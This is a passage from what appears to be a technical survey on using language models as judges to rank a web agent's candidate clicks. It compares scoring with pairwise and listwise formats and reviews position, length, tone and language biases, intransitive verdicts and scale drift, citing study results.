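Comparing gave a better order on all three tasks. It also gave clearly better values for distances, but no better values for spelling. People may find it easier to compare two distances than to estimate either one, but a language model may not have that difficulty. The 2014 version recommends measuring both kinds of noise on a few items with known answers before choosing a format.

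The theory also leaves out much of what a planner needs. Shah and colleagues require the true values to add up to zero to make them identifiable, so their analysis does not cover whether comparisons can recover the overall level of the values. They also require a chain of comparisons between any two items. If a judge compares clicks only with others on the same page, no chain links different pages, and the values on each page are known only up to a separate constant.

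### When the size of a difference is worth keeping

Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, defends comparisons on practical grounds. Keeping only which of two scores is higher discards the size of the gap, but that matters only if the size was trustworthy. Sood compared a small model's scores for 480 chat responses with GPT-5's scores, which served as the standard. The correlation was only 0.39, and 61 percent of the scores from the small model, GPT-4.1-nano, were exactly 0.85. When it gave two responses different scores, however, it agreed with GPT-5 about their order 73.6 percent of the time.

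These verdicts came from separate scores, so they don't show that the small model would do better if it saw two responses together. The 73.6 percent agreement excludes ties, and it falls to 64.1 percent if ties count as half right. The scores remained somewhat comparable even though the analysis mixes responses to different prompts, which is mild evidence for pointwise scoring.

In a smaller test with pairs of responses to the same prompt, the judge ordered the responses correctly in 22 of the 26 cases without a tie. It was right in all 18 cases that involved a model set up to be unhelpful, but in only four of the other eight. Sood accepts that comparisons alone are insufficient for setting safety thresholds and for weighing drawbacks against benefits. For those uses, a planner needs the level of the estimates or the gaps between them.

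Whitfill and Slocum (2025) make a stronger objection in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. They prove that no training method that receives only verdicts of better or worse can always find the model its developer would prefer. In their proof, model 1 gives the better answer to one prompt and model 2 gives the better answer to another. Two developers agree on which answers are better, but they disagree about which prompt matters more. They would give identical verdicts, so the method must choose the same model for both, even though one of them would prefer the other model. Similarly, if an agent can improve its choices on only one of two pages, rankings cannot show where better clicks matter more.

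Repeated comparisons do not necessarily solve this problem. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a consistent preference implies a large gap, but a judge can be certain about a trivial difference. Whitfill and Slocum give the example of correcting an obvious spelling error in one answer and dangerous medical advice in another. People would almost always prefer the corrected answer in both cases, so their choices would make the two improvements look equally important. Training data also usually contain only one comparison of each pair, which doesn't show how often the preference would hold.

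Their remedy is to ask people how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. In a test with 401 cases, labelers judged pairs of answers to three prompts and then chose between two models that differed only on those prompts. A method using the stated payments favored a model that the labeler liked at least as much as the other in 90.3 percent of cases, compared with 83.3 percent for a method using only the preferences.

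This supports recording how much better one answer is than another, but not judging answers one at a time, because the labelers saw both answers when they named a price. It also doesn't show a need for absolute scores. Whitfill and Slocum prove that adding a separate constant to the rewards for each prompt does not change which model is best, since the same prompts arrive whichever model answers them. A planner's actions, however, determine which pages it reaches, so adding a constant to the rewards on one page can change which action it chooses.

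### What would decide between them

These results rest on different assumptions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Shah and colleagues assume that a known formula relates the gap between two candidates to the chance of each verdict, so the gap can be estimated from how often each verdict occurs. Whitfill and Slocum deny that this holds for human preferences. Sood assumes that the judge ranks candidates more reliably than it scores them, and that the ranking is enough to make the decision. None of the three establishes how a language model's mistakes are distributed, and repeating a judgment removes only the random mistakes.

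An experiment could measure this with a web agent on sites that the program can save and restore. It could use 200 pages, ranging from promising to nearly hopeless, with four candidate clicks on each. Running every click 100 times with the same agent would take 80,000 runs and give each action value a standard error of at most 0.05. Without seeing the results, one judge would score the clicks individually, score them together, compare them in pairs and rank them, with the same information and number of tokens for each method. The judge would also compare clicks from different pages.

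The experimenters could separately check the order within pages, the gaps, the order across pages and the level. They could then give each set of estimates to the same three planners: one that picks a click at once, a beam search, and a search that averages values and can stop early. A format might win with the first planner and lose with the others, which an experiment with a single planner would miss.

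Repeated verdicts would also test the assumption on which Shah and colleagues differ from Whitfill and Slocum. If pairs with the same measured gap produced about the same preference frequency on every page, a program could infer gaps from comparisons. But if a gap of 0.08 produced a 60 percent preference on one page and 95 percent on another, the frequencies would mostly reflect how easy the difference was to see, and the planner would need the judge to estimate the gap directly.

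## Bias from position, length and tone

A judge's verdict can depend on features unrelated to an action's value. Position bias is a change in verdict caused by the order of the candidates. On the booking page, it would lead a judge to prefer whichever of clicks A and B comes first. Verbosity bias is a preference for longer candidates that are no better, such as a click that the model proposed with a lengthy explanation.

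Candidate order can affect pairwise and listwise judging but not pointwise, where the judge sees only one candidate at a time. Length and tone can affect all three formats. Pointwise judging is also affected by the order of the scores when the prompt lists each possible score with a description. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) rotated five-point lists of this kind for six judge models. Without bias, each position on the list would get 20 percent of the choices. When Gemma-3-27B rated summaries, it chose the score listed last 31 percent of the time and the score listed first 11.5 percent. GPT-OSS-20B favored the score listed first. Changing the order of the scores changed the top-rated candidate on 15 to 41 percent of prompts.

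### Why comparing might magnify small differences

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Comparative Trap* that comparison draws attention to superficial differences. For example, an interviewer choosing between two engineers may favor the more fluent speaker even if the other has stronger technical skills. The paper cites psychological studies in which people focused on superficial differences when making comparisons. A judge that sees only one candidate can compare it only with the task.

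The form of the answer could produce a similar result without any shift in attention. Suppose two clicks both have a 0.70 chance of success, and confident wording raises the judge's estimate for one of them to 0.71. On a scale of five equal bands, both clicks score 4, so the bias doesn't show. If the judge has to choose between them, it picks the confidently worded one every time. The formats would then seem to differ greatly in bias, even though the judge made the same mistake in both.

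Jeong and colleagues tested judges on 319 misleading pairs and on 1,131 human judgments of ordinary pairs from MT-Bench, a set of general questions. In each misleading pair, one reply looked good but did not follow the instruction. The table shows the judges' percent agreement with people.

| Judge | Misleading pairs, scored alone | Misleading pairs, compared | Ordinary pairs, scored alone | Ordinary pairs, compared |
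|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 51.6 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 61.7 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 54.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 52.3 | 69.4 |

Scoring did better on the misleading pairs, but its lead shrank from 16 points with the weakest judge to two with the strongest. Comparing did better on the ordinary pairs, though this result may understate how well scoring can do, because the program weighted the possible scores by probability and averaged them only for the misleading pairs.

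The experimenters also read the judge's explanations for 100 wrong pairwise verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described the weaknesses of the reply it chose but gave them too little weight.

### Position and length effects since 2023

In 2023, Wang and colleagues reported that language-model judges favored answers in certain positions, and Saito and colleagues found that GPT-4 preferred longer answers to shorter ones of comparable quality. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reviews this work and cites a later finding that GPT-4 preferred long answers even when they were wrong. In studies from 2024 and 2025, swapping the order of two answers changed 25 to 50 percent of verdicts.

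Newer judges are less sensitive to answer order on average, but they vary widely. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, some released as late as March 2026. On MT-Bench, the typical judge changed 9 percent of its verdicts when the order of the answers changed. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, it changed 17 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose each position almost equally often, while Qwen 3 8B chose one position 69 percent of the time. Qwen was also almost perfectly consistent when the experimenters repeated a call in the same order, so repetition alone would not have exposed its bias.

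The same study found almost no verbosity bias. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) added filler to replies and reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. On a scale where zero means no length preference, Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, both favoring the padded reply. Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12, a slight preference for the shorter one. Adding filler is the better test because it changes length without adding merit. Natural replies differ in both length and quality, so a correlation across them cannot separate their effects. Norman and colleagues also warn against generalizing from their single prompt.

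A judge's position bias also varies with the task and the layout of the prompt. In Zarei, Chang and colleagues' *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared summaries of 200 news articles. Swapping the order of two summaries of similar length changed 24 to 53 percent of verdicts. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favored the summary next to the article, whether the article came before or after the summaries.

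A model's position bias can differ greatly between tests. Norman and colleagues found Claude Haiku 4.5 only slightly biased on MT-Bench. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which also used summaries, its verdict depended on their order in 908 cases. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of those cases, and whichever came first in only one.

Reasoning before the verdict reduces both biases. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested the small model Qwen 3 4B with reasoning off and on. Turning reasoning on raised the share of verdicts that stayed the same from 83 to 91 percent when the replies were reordered, and from 74 to 83 percent when the worse reply was padded. Norman and colleagues switched reasoning off where they could, so their figures may overstate the bias of judges that reason. But reasoning does not remove the bias, since GPT-OSS-120B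 reasoned before judging the news summaries and still changed 24 percent of its verdicts.

### Longer lists

With only a few candidates, position bias can be mild. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) reports 15,000 rankings of five replies, in which each position came first between 17.9 and 22.4 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected without bias. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answer among the four options of exam questions. GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 3.6 points and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B's by 15.3, while a model that reasoned at length was almost unaffected. But exam questions have one right answer, which makes them easier to judge on their merits than a choice between two reasonable clicks.

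Position bias grows as the list gets longer. In Lin, Seth and colleagues' *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models had to pick the one correct option from lists of 5 to 160. When the list held 160 possible medical diagnoses, Qwen3-30B chose from the first fifth 46 percent of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B did so 81 percent of the time. Adding irrelevant text to a short list did not cause a similar loss of accuracy, so prompt length was not the main problem.

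*Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2025) found less position bias on shorter lists. When a model ranked films, its consistency across different orders fell from 0.67 with 10 films to 0.47 with 30. Building the ranking by repeated selection, much as Agent Q does, raised consistency to 0.75 with 10 films and 0.69 with 30, which is a point in favor of Agent Q's extra calls. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* also found that asking for the whole list directly produced more position bias than the other listwise methods it tested.

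Long lists do not always have this effect. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), people and language models chose songs from 48 positions, and most models favored early positions much less than people did. In any case, an agent that considers four to eight clicks has a list closer in length to the short ones.

### Three distractors

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested how well scoring and comparing each resist irrelevant features, which they call distractors. The distractors were assertive wording, prolix wording (longer and more complicated) and sycophantic wording (flattering or overly agreeable). The judges were two Llama models with 3 and 70 billion parameters and two Qwen models with 3 and 72 billion. In pointwise judging, each reply's score was the average of the possible scores from 1 to 7, weighted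 by the probability the model gave each one. In pairwise judging, the model chose one reply or a tie, and its answers from both orders of the replies were combined.

The first experiment used 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting rules that a program could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. GPT-4 wrote a reply that followed all three rules, then rewrote it with each distractor. The judges had to assess only whether the replies followed the rules, so the original and the rewritten reply should have tied.

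The second experiment used pairs of replies from MT-Bench. The experimenters recorded which reply each judge preferred, then had another model add a distractor to the losing reply. They counted a flip if that reply then won.

| Judge | Equal replies tied, scored (%) | Equal replies tied, compared (%) | Verdicts flipped, scored (%) | Verdicts flipped, compared (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.6 | 2.4 | 9.3 | 32.8 |
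| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.2 | 3.2 | 8.8 | 37.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.5 | 6.5 | 10.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 88.0 | 7.3 | 8.9 | 32.3 |

Each distractor flipped about 35 percent of pairwise verdicts and 9 to 10 percent of score-based ones. The larger judges were no more resistant than the smaller ones. In another test, rewriting the replies of the three lowest-ranked models to sound more assertive raised those models considerably in a ranking based on pairwise comparisons, and less in one based on scores.

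Tripathi and colleagues excluded GPT judges because GPT models had written or edited the test material, had a strong position bias and did not provide the token probabilities the method needed. The four judges they tested date from 2024 and did not reason before answering. The shrinking gap in Jeong's results suggests that stronger judges might show a smaller difference between the formats.

### Resistant scores or coarse ones?

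If a judge gave every reply a 7, distractors would never change its scores, but the scores would be useless for telling better replies from worse ones. The tied scores therefore need a second test of whether the judges could still detect real differences.

In a third experiment, GPT-4 wrote replies that broke one, two or all three formatting rules, along with assertive versions of these faulty replies. The 70-billion and 72-billion-parameter judges then had to rank a fully correct reply above each faulty one. Without assertive wording, they usually did so whether they compared the replies or scored them, especially when the faulty reply broke more rules. Assertive wording made comparisons much less accurate when the faulty reply broke one or two rules, but barely changed the accuracy of scoring.

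A tie did not count as correct in this test, so the scores must have reflected the broken rules. This is good evidence that the scale was not too coarse to be useful. But a missing keyword is much easier to see than the difference between a 0.70 and a 0.62 chance of a correct booking. Tripathi and colleagues did not test subtler faults, and in this experiment they did not use the small judges or the other two distractors.

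The reported tie rates of 85 to 93 percent may also hide small shifts in the scores. The paper defines a tie as two identical scores, but probability-weighted averages for two different texts are almost never identical. Rates this high therefore imply some rounding, which the paper does not explain. Suppose a judge gives the original reply a 70 percent chance of a 7 and a 30 percent chance of a 6, and the assertive reply an 80 percent chance of a 7 and a 20 percent chance of a 6. The averages are 6.7 and 6.8, and rounding both to 7 would hide the judge's preference for the assertive reply. Comparing the unrounded averages would show whether distractors had shifted the scores in a consistent direction.

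Some of the supposedly equal replies may also have differed in quality. In one example in the paper, one rule forbids the words "yes" and "no". The assertive version describes the Arctic as "no place for the faint of heart" and later uses "no" again, so it breaks a rule that the original follows. Giving these two replies the same score would be a mistake, though one example does not show how common the problem was.

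The MT-Bench experiment did not include a neutral rewrite, so some flips may have come from the rewriting itself rather than the distractor. This would affect both formats. But a reply that only reached a tie did not count as a flip, and scores probably produced more ties. Together, the experiments show that distractors swayed these judges' pairwise verdicts more easily than their scores. It is still unclear how much of the 26-point difference came from the comparison itself and how much from coarser reporting of the scores.

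### Judging both orders

The usual remedy for position bias is to show each pair in both orders and treat conflicting verdicts as a tie. This doubles the number of calls and cancels a fixed preference for one position. It doesn't correct for tone, because a candidate's confident wording is the same in both orders. Tripathi's program combined both orders, and distractors still flipped 35 percent of the verdicts.

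Judging both orders also distorts the gaps that a program infers from repeated verdicts. Take a judge that follows the Bradley-Terry model but picks the first of two equal clicks 80 percent of the time. The log-odds gap between clicks A and B is 0.358, so A would win 59 percent of comparisons without position bias. With it, A wins 85 percent when it comes first and 26 percent when it comes second. The average is 56 percent, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.230. *OSCAR* (2026) gives the approximate rule for candidates of nearly equal quality. The inferred gap shrinks by the factor

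1 − D²

where D is the difference between the chances of picking the first and the second of two equal candidates. Here D is 0.6 and the factor is 0.64.

Discarding conflicting verdicts causes the opposite error. A wins 67 percent of the remaining pairs, so the gap looks twice as large as it is. A program that needs accurate gaps can avoid both errors by estimating the position effect along with the hidden values.

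### Ties, length limits and shuffled lists

Allowing ties did not by itself make Zarei's judges more consistent, though it should help a judge that would otherwise choose by position. When the judges gave an overall verdict, allowing ties increased disagreement between the two orders in six of eight settings. Judges often answered "equal" in one order and named a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 chose "equal" only once in 1,200 pairs with the article first, yet its disagreement rose from 53 to 70 percent.

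Allowing ties worked better when the judges assessed four criteria separately and wrote an analysis of both summaries first. Ties and analysis together cut disagreement by 44 to 65 percent, compared with judging the criteria without either. Much of this consistency came from ties. In the eight settings, the judges called the summaries equal in both orders 51 to 67 percent of the time and named the same winner in both orders only 9 to 29 percent of the time. An agent would still need some way to choose between clicks in the undecided cases.

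Disagreement also remained highest on informativeness, the criterion that depends most on content. With both measures in place, median disagreement was 43 percent for informativeness and 4 percent for fluency. Choosing a click is more like judging informativeness, because the wording of a click reveals little about its value.

Zarei and colleagues controlled for length by having the models rewrite each summary until it was close to a target word count. The longer summary's share of wins then fell from 74 to 57 percent. Length limits don't control for tone, though, and rewriting can change the content. A longer reply can also win because it is better. In *Judging the Judges*, the five judges compared complete replies with versions that had useful material removed, and they preferred the complete ones 88 to 100 percent of the time.

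Lin and colleagues tested two methods for long lists: shuffling the options several times and combining the answers, and choosing winners from small groups. With 160 options, each method raised accuracy by about 20 points. Shuffling a list only once spreads the bias evenly over many decisions but leaves each ranking biased. Shuffling also helps some pointwise judges when the prompt lists the scores. For those judges, Xu and colleagues found that three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten gave.

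To reduce the effect of contrast between replies, Jeong and colleagues have the judge analyze each reply without seeing the other, then compare the replies with both analyses in view. On the misleading pairs, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 68 to 78 percent, the same as with scoring. On ordinary pairs, accuracy fell from 67 to 64 percent. Telling a judge to ignore a feature takes less compute but is unreliable. Tripathi told the pairwise judge not to be influenced by position or length, and wordy replies still won.

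### A preference for English

Judges can also favor a language. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, published in January 2026, seven models chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to exam questions in 15 languages. In one set of tests, one answer was in English and the other in another language. The experimenters told the judges to ignore the language, and they swapped the order of the answers for all models except GPT-5.1. Most judges were more accurate when the correct answer was in English, which means they favored English. When the question was in another language, some judges preferred answers in that language instead.

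A possible explanation is that judges favor text they find predictable. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. The study found only a moderate correlation, around −0.3 to −0.4, between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity. Language still mattered after the researchers accounted for perplexity, particularly for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba.

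Earlier studies found that pointwise judges also give lower scores to text in such languages. *Fairness or Fluency?* did not score answers one at a time, so it cannot show whether comparing them makes the bias stronger.

### From replies to actions

Nearly all these experiments used written text. The closest test with actions is Wang's *Advertising to Agents* (2026), in which a model had to call one of two software tools to carry out a request. When the tools had identical descriptions, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini chose the first-listed tool about 72 percentage points more often than the second. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favored the second in a smaller exploratory test. The order had no effect on GPT-5.4-nano when one tool did not cover the region or language the task required. *BiasBusters* (2025) likewise found that models rely more on position when none of several equivalent tools stands out.

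Praise in a tool's description, such as "world-class", raised the tool's share of choices by about 43 percentage points. It also led GPT-5.4-nano to choose a tool whose numerical limit was too small for the task 51 percent of the time, up from 16 percent without praise. These models were choosing an action to take, not evaluating candidates for another program. Wang did not have them score each tool alone, so the results show that order and tone can affect choices between actions, but not how ranking compares with scoring.

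We can only infer how these biases would affect the booking page. The clicks are short, so length and tone would enter mainly through the explanations the model attaches to them. Position would probably matter most between A and B, whose values are so close that choosing the wrong one would do little harm. A confident explanation that pushed C ahead of A would do much more harm, lowering the chance of a correct booking to 0.35.

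The order of the list could also reinforce the agent's usual choices. If the program lists the clicks by how often the model proposed them, B would come first, and a judge that favored the first position would tend to pick B over the better click. Shuffling the clicks would prevent this.

### Measuring a distractor in units of success

An experiment could test whether a judge resists distractors or its scores are just too coarse to show their effect, by measuring how large a true difference in value a distractor can outweigh. It would need web pages that a program can restore and clicks with known chances of success. Each click would get a plain explanation, a neutral rewrite as a control, and assertive and longer versions with the same content. The altered explanation would sometimes go to the better click and sometimes to the worse one. The same judge would give each click an unrounded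 score on its own and also compare clicks in pairs, with the order balanced.

The experimenters would measure how much an extra 0.10 chance of success and assertive wording each raise the average score, then measure the same two effects on the log-odds of preferring a click in comparisons. Dividing the wording effect by the success effect expresses the distractor as an amount of success in either format, however coarse the scale. If assertive wording were worth a 0.05 chance of success in scores and 0.15 in comparisons, it could lift B above A only when the judge compared them, and comparing would magnify distractors. If it were worth 0.15 in both, the tied scores in Tripathi's experiments would have hidden a bias that the two formats share.

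## Cycles, drifting scales and the influence of other options

A biased judge can still be consistent. If it always prefers the more confident explanation, its verdicts fit a single ranking, though a poor one. Other judges are inconsistent, which is evidence against their having an implicit value function even when nobody knows the true action values. Their comparisons can form a cycle, their scores can drift from one call or page to the next, and adding or removing an option can change how they order the rest.

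### A cycle of three clicks

Suppose a judge compares the clicks on the booking page in pairs and uses a different criterion each time. It prefers A to B because party size comes first on the form, B to C because C searches for the wrong time, and C to A because pressing "Find a table" looks closer to the goal. It also prefers all three to D. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) call changing criteria from pair to pair "situational preference".

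A knockout tournament always produces a winner from these verdicts, but the winner depends on the draw:

| First round | Final | Winner | Chance of a correct booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–D and B–C | A–B | A | 0.70 |
| B–D and A–C | B–C | B | 0.62 |
| C–D and A–B | A–C | C | 0.35 |

Whichever click meets D first wins the tournament. With a random draw, the average chance of a correct booking is 0.557, slightly lower than the 0.564 the agent achieves without a judge.

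A Borda count, here a count of wins, gives A, B and C two wins each and D none. A Bradley-Terry fit also gives A, B and C equal values and places D below them. Breaking the tie at random gives the same average as the knockout, but the program can detect the tie and request more comparisons.

Repeated verdicts can break the tie. Suppose the judge prefers A to B 90 percent of the time, B to C 80 percent and C to A 60 percent. Leaving D aside, A wins 65 percent of its comparisons, B 45 percent and C 40 percent, so the Borda count puts A first. The Bradley-Terry fit gives the same order, because with equal numbers of comparisons per pair it matches each click's total wins. But it cannot match the individual preferences:

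| Pair | Judge's preference (%) | Bradley-Terry fit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90 | 63 |
| B over C | 80 | 53 |
| A over C | 40 | 67 |

A planner that relied on the gaps between the fitted values would treat A and B as much closer than the judge's direct comparisons suggest.

A cycle among single verdicts can also arise by chance. A judge that follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with the true log-odds of success as its hidden values, still puts A, B and C in a cycle 17 percent of the time if it compares each pair once. Random guessing would do so 25 percent of the time. Only cycles that persist when the program repeats the comparisons are strong evidence against fixed hidden values.

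### How often judges contradict themselves

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured contradictions on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general instructions. For each instruction, a judge compared answers from three models, seeing each pair twice in each order. The paper varied the gap in quality between the models. The table gives the percentage of instructions on which the three verdicts contradicted one another.

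| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Best well ahead, middle well ahead of worst | 3.98 | 21.37 |
| Best well ahead, other two close | 5.96 | 22.48 |
| Best two close, worst well behind | 3.98 | 22.86 |
| All three close | 8.45 | 20.87 |

The stronger judge contradicted itself most often when all three models were close. The weaker judge contradicted itself about equally often in every group, because the order of the answers affected at least one of its verdicts on more than 96 percent of instructions.

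Most of these contradictions involve ties. Xu and colleagues counted an average preference between 47.5 and 52.5 percent as a tie, so a contradiction could arise when, for example, A beat B but both tied with C. Without the tie band, only actual cycles counted as contradictions, and GPT-4-Turbo's rates fell to between 0.25 and 2.86 percent. Position bias also contributed heavily. In the group where all three models were close, 67 of the 68 contradictions occurred on instructions where swapping the answers changed at least one verdict.

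Contradictions can affect a ranking even without producing a cycle in the overall results. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models by how often each beat a single baseline model, then repeated the ranking with each model as the baseline. Only four kept the same rank throughout. Comparing all pairs and fitting a Bradley-Terry model removed the need for a baseline and agreed slightly better with human rankings. If an agent compared every page with one saved page of known value, its ranking could also depend on which page it had saved.

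The statisticians Kendall and Smith devised a simple measure of such contradictions. A circular triad is a set of three items whose comparisons form a cycle. If item i wins s(i) of its comparisons among N items, the number of circular triads is

T = N(N − 1)(N − 2)/6 − Σ s(i)(s(i) − 1)/2

The coefficient of consistency is 1 − T/T_max, where T is the number of circular triads and T_max is the largest number possible for N items. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 when T equals T_max.

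With four clicks, T_max is 2, so the judge that put A, B and C in a cycle has one circular triad and a coefficient of 0.5. A judge that guesses would also average 0.5. A judge whose only mistake was preferring D to A would have two circular triads and a coefficient of 0, but A would still tie with B for first place.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, used this coefficient to test models that prioritized homeless households for services and emergency patients for treatment. They also measured how well rankings from separate runs agreed. Llama was the most consistent within a run, but Qwen gave the most stable rankings across runs. A judge can be perfectly consistent within each run and still be unstable across runs. If it generated a new random ranking for each run and answered every comparison from that ranking, it would never produce a cycle, but its rankings would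 agree across runs only by chance.

The coefficient also depends on the number of items. If 10 percent of triads are circular, the coefficient is 0.80 for four clicks but 0.72 for eight. The percentage of circular triads is therefore a better measure for comparing judges on lists of different lengths.

### When another option changes the order

A judge that ranks a list can also contradict itself by reversing the order of two options when a third changes. Tripathi and colleagues tested this with two Llama 3 models and replies from UltraFeedback, a collection of model answers. A judge ranked replies A, B and C, then A, B and D. The researchers kept A and B in the same positions in both lists and counted how often the judge reversed their order. They also counted triples in which A beat B and B beat C, but A did not beat C.

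| Judge | Contradictory triples (%) | A and B reversed, changed reply last (%) | A and B reversed, changed reply first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.8 | 10.5 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.6 | 7.1 | 13.5 |

The third reply had more influence when the judge read it before A and B. Tripathi and colleagues did not report how often the order changed when a judge ranked the same three replies twice, so some reversals may still be due to chance.

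Such reversals violate the Plackett-Luce model's assumption of constant odds. They also affect Agent Q's repeated selection, because after each removal the judge may order the remaining actions differently than it would have in the full list.

A choice-set effect can improve a judgment. In the contest problem that Buvanesh and colleagues studied, seeing the correct answer helped the model notice a faulty assumption in a wrong one. Seeing other possible clicks can likewise give the judge better evidence about A or B. Counting reversals does not show whether a new option improved the judge's estimate or distracted the judge.

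### Conflicts between scores and comparisons

A judge can also score B higher than A but prefer A in a direct comparison. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines two types of inconsistency and proposes a remedy for each.

Score-comparison inconsistency occurs when the scores a judge gives two options imply a different result from its direct comparison of them. This includes a tie in one format and a winner in the other. If A and B both score 4 out of 5 but the judge prefers A in the direct comparison, this counts as inconsistent, although the scale may be too coarse to separate them.

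Pairwise transitivity inconsistency means that the comparisons contradict each other. This happens when A beats B and B beats C but A does not beat C, or when A ties with B and B ties with C but A and C do not tie.

A sensible judge can produce the second form. Suppose a judge knows the true chances on the booking page but calls a tie whenever they differ by less than 0.30. Then A and B tie, B and C tie, and A beats C. These verdicts meet the definition of inconsistency, but they follow from correct values and a limited ability to see small differences.

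The remedy for scores is to use a 100-point scale and take the probability-weighted mean. For comparisons, Wang and colleagues add up the probabilities that the judge gives each result in the two orders. For example, with A first, the judge might give A a 60 percent chance of being better, B 30 percent and a tie 10 percent. With B first, it might give A 40 percent, B 50 percent and a tie 10 percent. The usual method takes the most likely result from each order, which gives one verdict for each click, and declares a tie. Adding the probabilities gives A 1.00, B 0.80 and a tie 0.20, so A wins. Another version keeps the verdict from whichever order has the lower perplexity under the model.

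The tests used questions from MT-Bench and ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests. "Exact match" is the percentage of comparisons that agree with reference verdicts that people have checked. Each cell shows the results before and after the remedy.

| Judge | Score-comparison conflicts (%) | Sets of four with a contradiction (%) | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7 → 29.2 | 32.4 → 8.1 | 72.1 → 78.9 |
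| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7 → 23.8 | 20.3 → 3.8 | 75.7 → 81.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3 → 14.9 | 7.2 → 1.9 | 80.4 → 81.6 |
| GPT-4o | 28.0 → 22.6 | 11.7 → 2.8 | 78.7 → 81.5 |

The rates for sets of four are higher than rates for triples would be, because each set contains four triples and a single contradiction is enough for the set to count. With sets of five, GPT-4o's original rate was 24.3 percent.

The gain in exact match is hard to interpret. When the reference has a winner, a tie always counts as wrong, so even breaking ties by coin flip would improve the result. But deciding every comparison by coin flip would create cycles in most sets of four, so the sharp fall in contradictions is good evidence that the discarded probabilities held useful information. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* reports a similar effect. Combining the probabilities from both orders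 before choosing a winner cut Llama-3.1-8B's rate of contradictory triples from 21.8 to 2.3 percent.

The conflict between formats was harder to reduce. After the remedy, scores and comparisons still disagreed on 15 to 29 percent of pairs. The choice of format can therefore change which of an agent's possible clicks the same judge prefers. A conflict does not show which format was right, and fewer conflicts could mean that both formats now make the same mistake.

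### Drifting scales

Scores from a single pass cannot form a cycle, but a program that scores clicks again for each comparison can produce one. The judge might give A 4 and B 3, then B 4 and C 3, then C 4 and A 3. Storing each click's first score prevents this but preserves any error in that score. Xu and colleagues do not establish how often turning scores into comparisons creates contradictions.

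Drift between pages is harder to detect. Suppose a judge correctly scores A at 0.70 but scores every click on a later page 0.20 too high, so that a click that succeeds 55 percent of the time gets 0.75. The order of the later page's clicks and the gaps between them are still correct, so a test for cycles would not detect the error, but a best-first search would continue from that click instead of A. Comparisons within a page don't show how good its clicks are relative to those on other pages, whereas drifting scores give a wrong answer that the program may rely on.

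The choice of scale can also cause drift. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* compares scores from a nine-point and a 99-point scale. When the judges gave no explanation, changing the scale reversed about 8 percent of the preferences implied by GPT-4o's mean scores and 4 percent of those implied by Llama-3.1-8B's. When they did, the figures were about 7 and 15 percent.

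A finer scale can lead a model to favor round numbers. On the 99-point scale, GPT-4o gave each multiple of five an average probability of 3.6 percent, compared with 0.2 percent for each neighboring number. A program can avoid drift between prompts by keeping the same scale and wording throughout a search, but this does not prevent drift between pages, because the page changes.

### Does consistency bring accuracy?

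*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tried to make a judge more consistent by removing contradictions from its training data. A large model, Qwen2.5-Max, first compared pairs of answers from 14 models, with each pair shown in both orders. The method then found groups of answers in which a chain of preferences led from any answer to any other. It ranked the answers in each group by number of wins and discarded every verdict that disagreed with that ranking.

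In the booking example, A, B and C would form such a group. Since they have equal numbers of wins, the program would treat them as tied and discard all three verdicts in the cycle, but keep their wins over D. On the real data, the program kept about 80 percent of the verdicts.

Yu and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen2.5-7B on the remaining verdicts and tested it on answers from seven other models. Its verdicts put 50.5 percent of the answers in contradictory groups, compared with 64.3 percent for a judge trained on all the data. Removing 20 percent of the data at random had little effect. These percentages are much higher than Xu's because a few ties and cycles can put most of the seven answers in one group.

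Agreement with people rose only from 66.5 to 67.1 percent. The filtering therefore made the judge much more consistent but barely more accurate.

Written reasoning can even raise accuracy and inconsistency together. In the judgment-distribution study, judges compared pairs of MT-Bench replies with or without explaining themselves first:

| Judge | Explanation first | Accuracy (%) | Contradictory triples (%) |
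|---|---|---|---|
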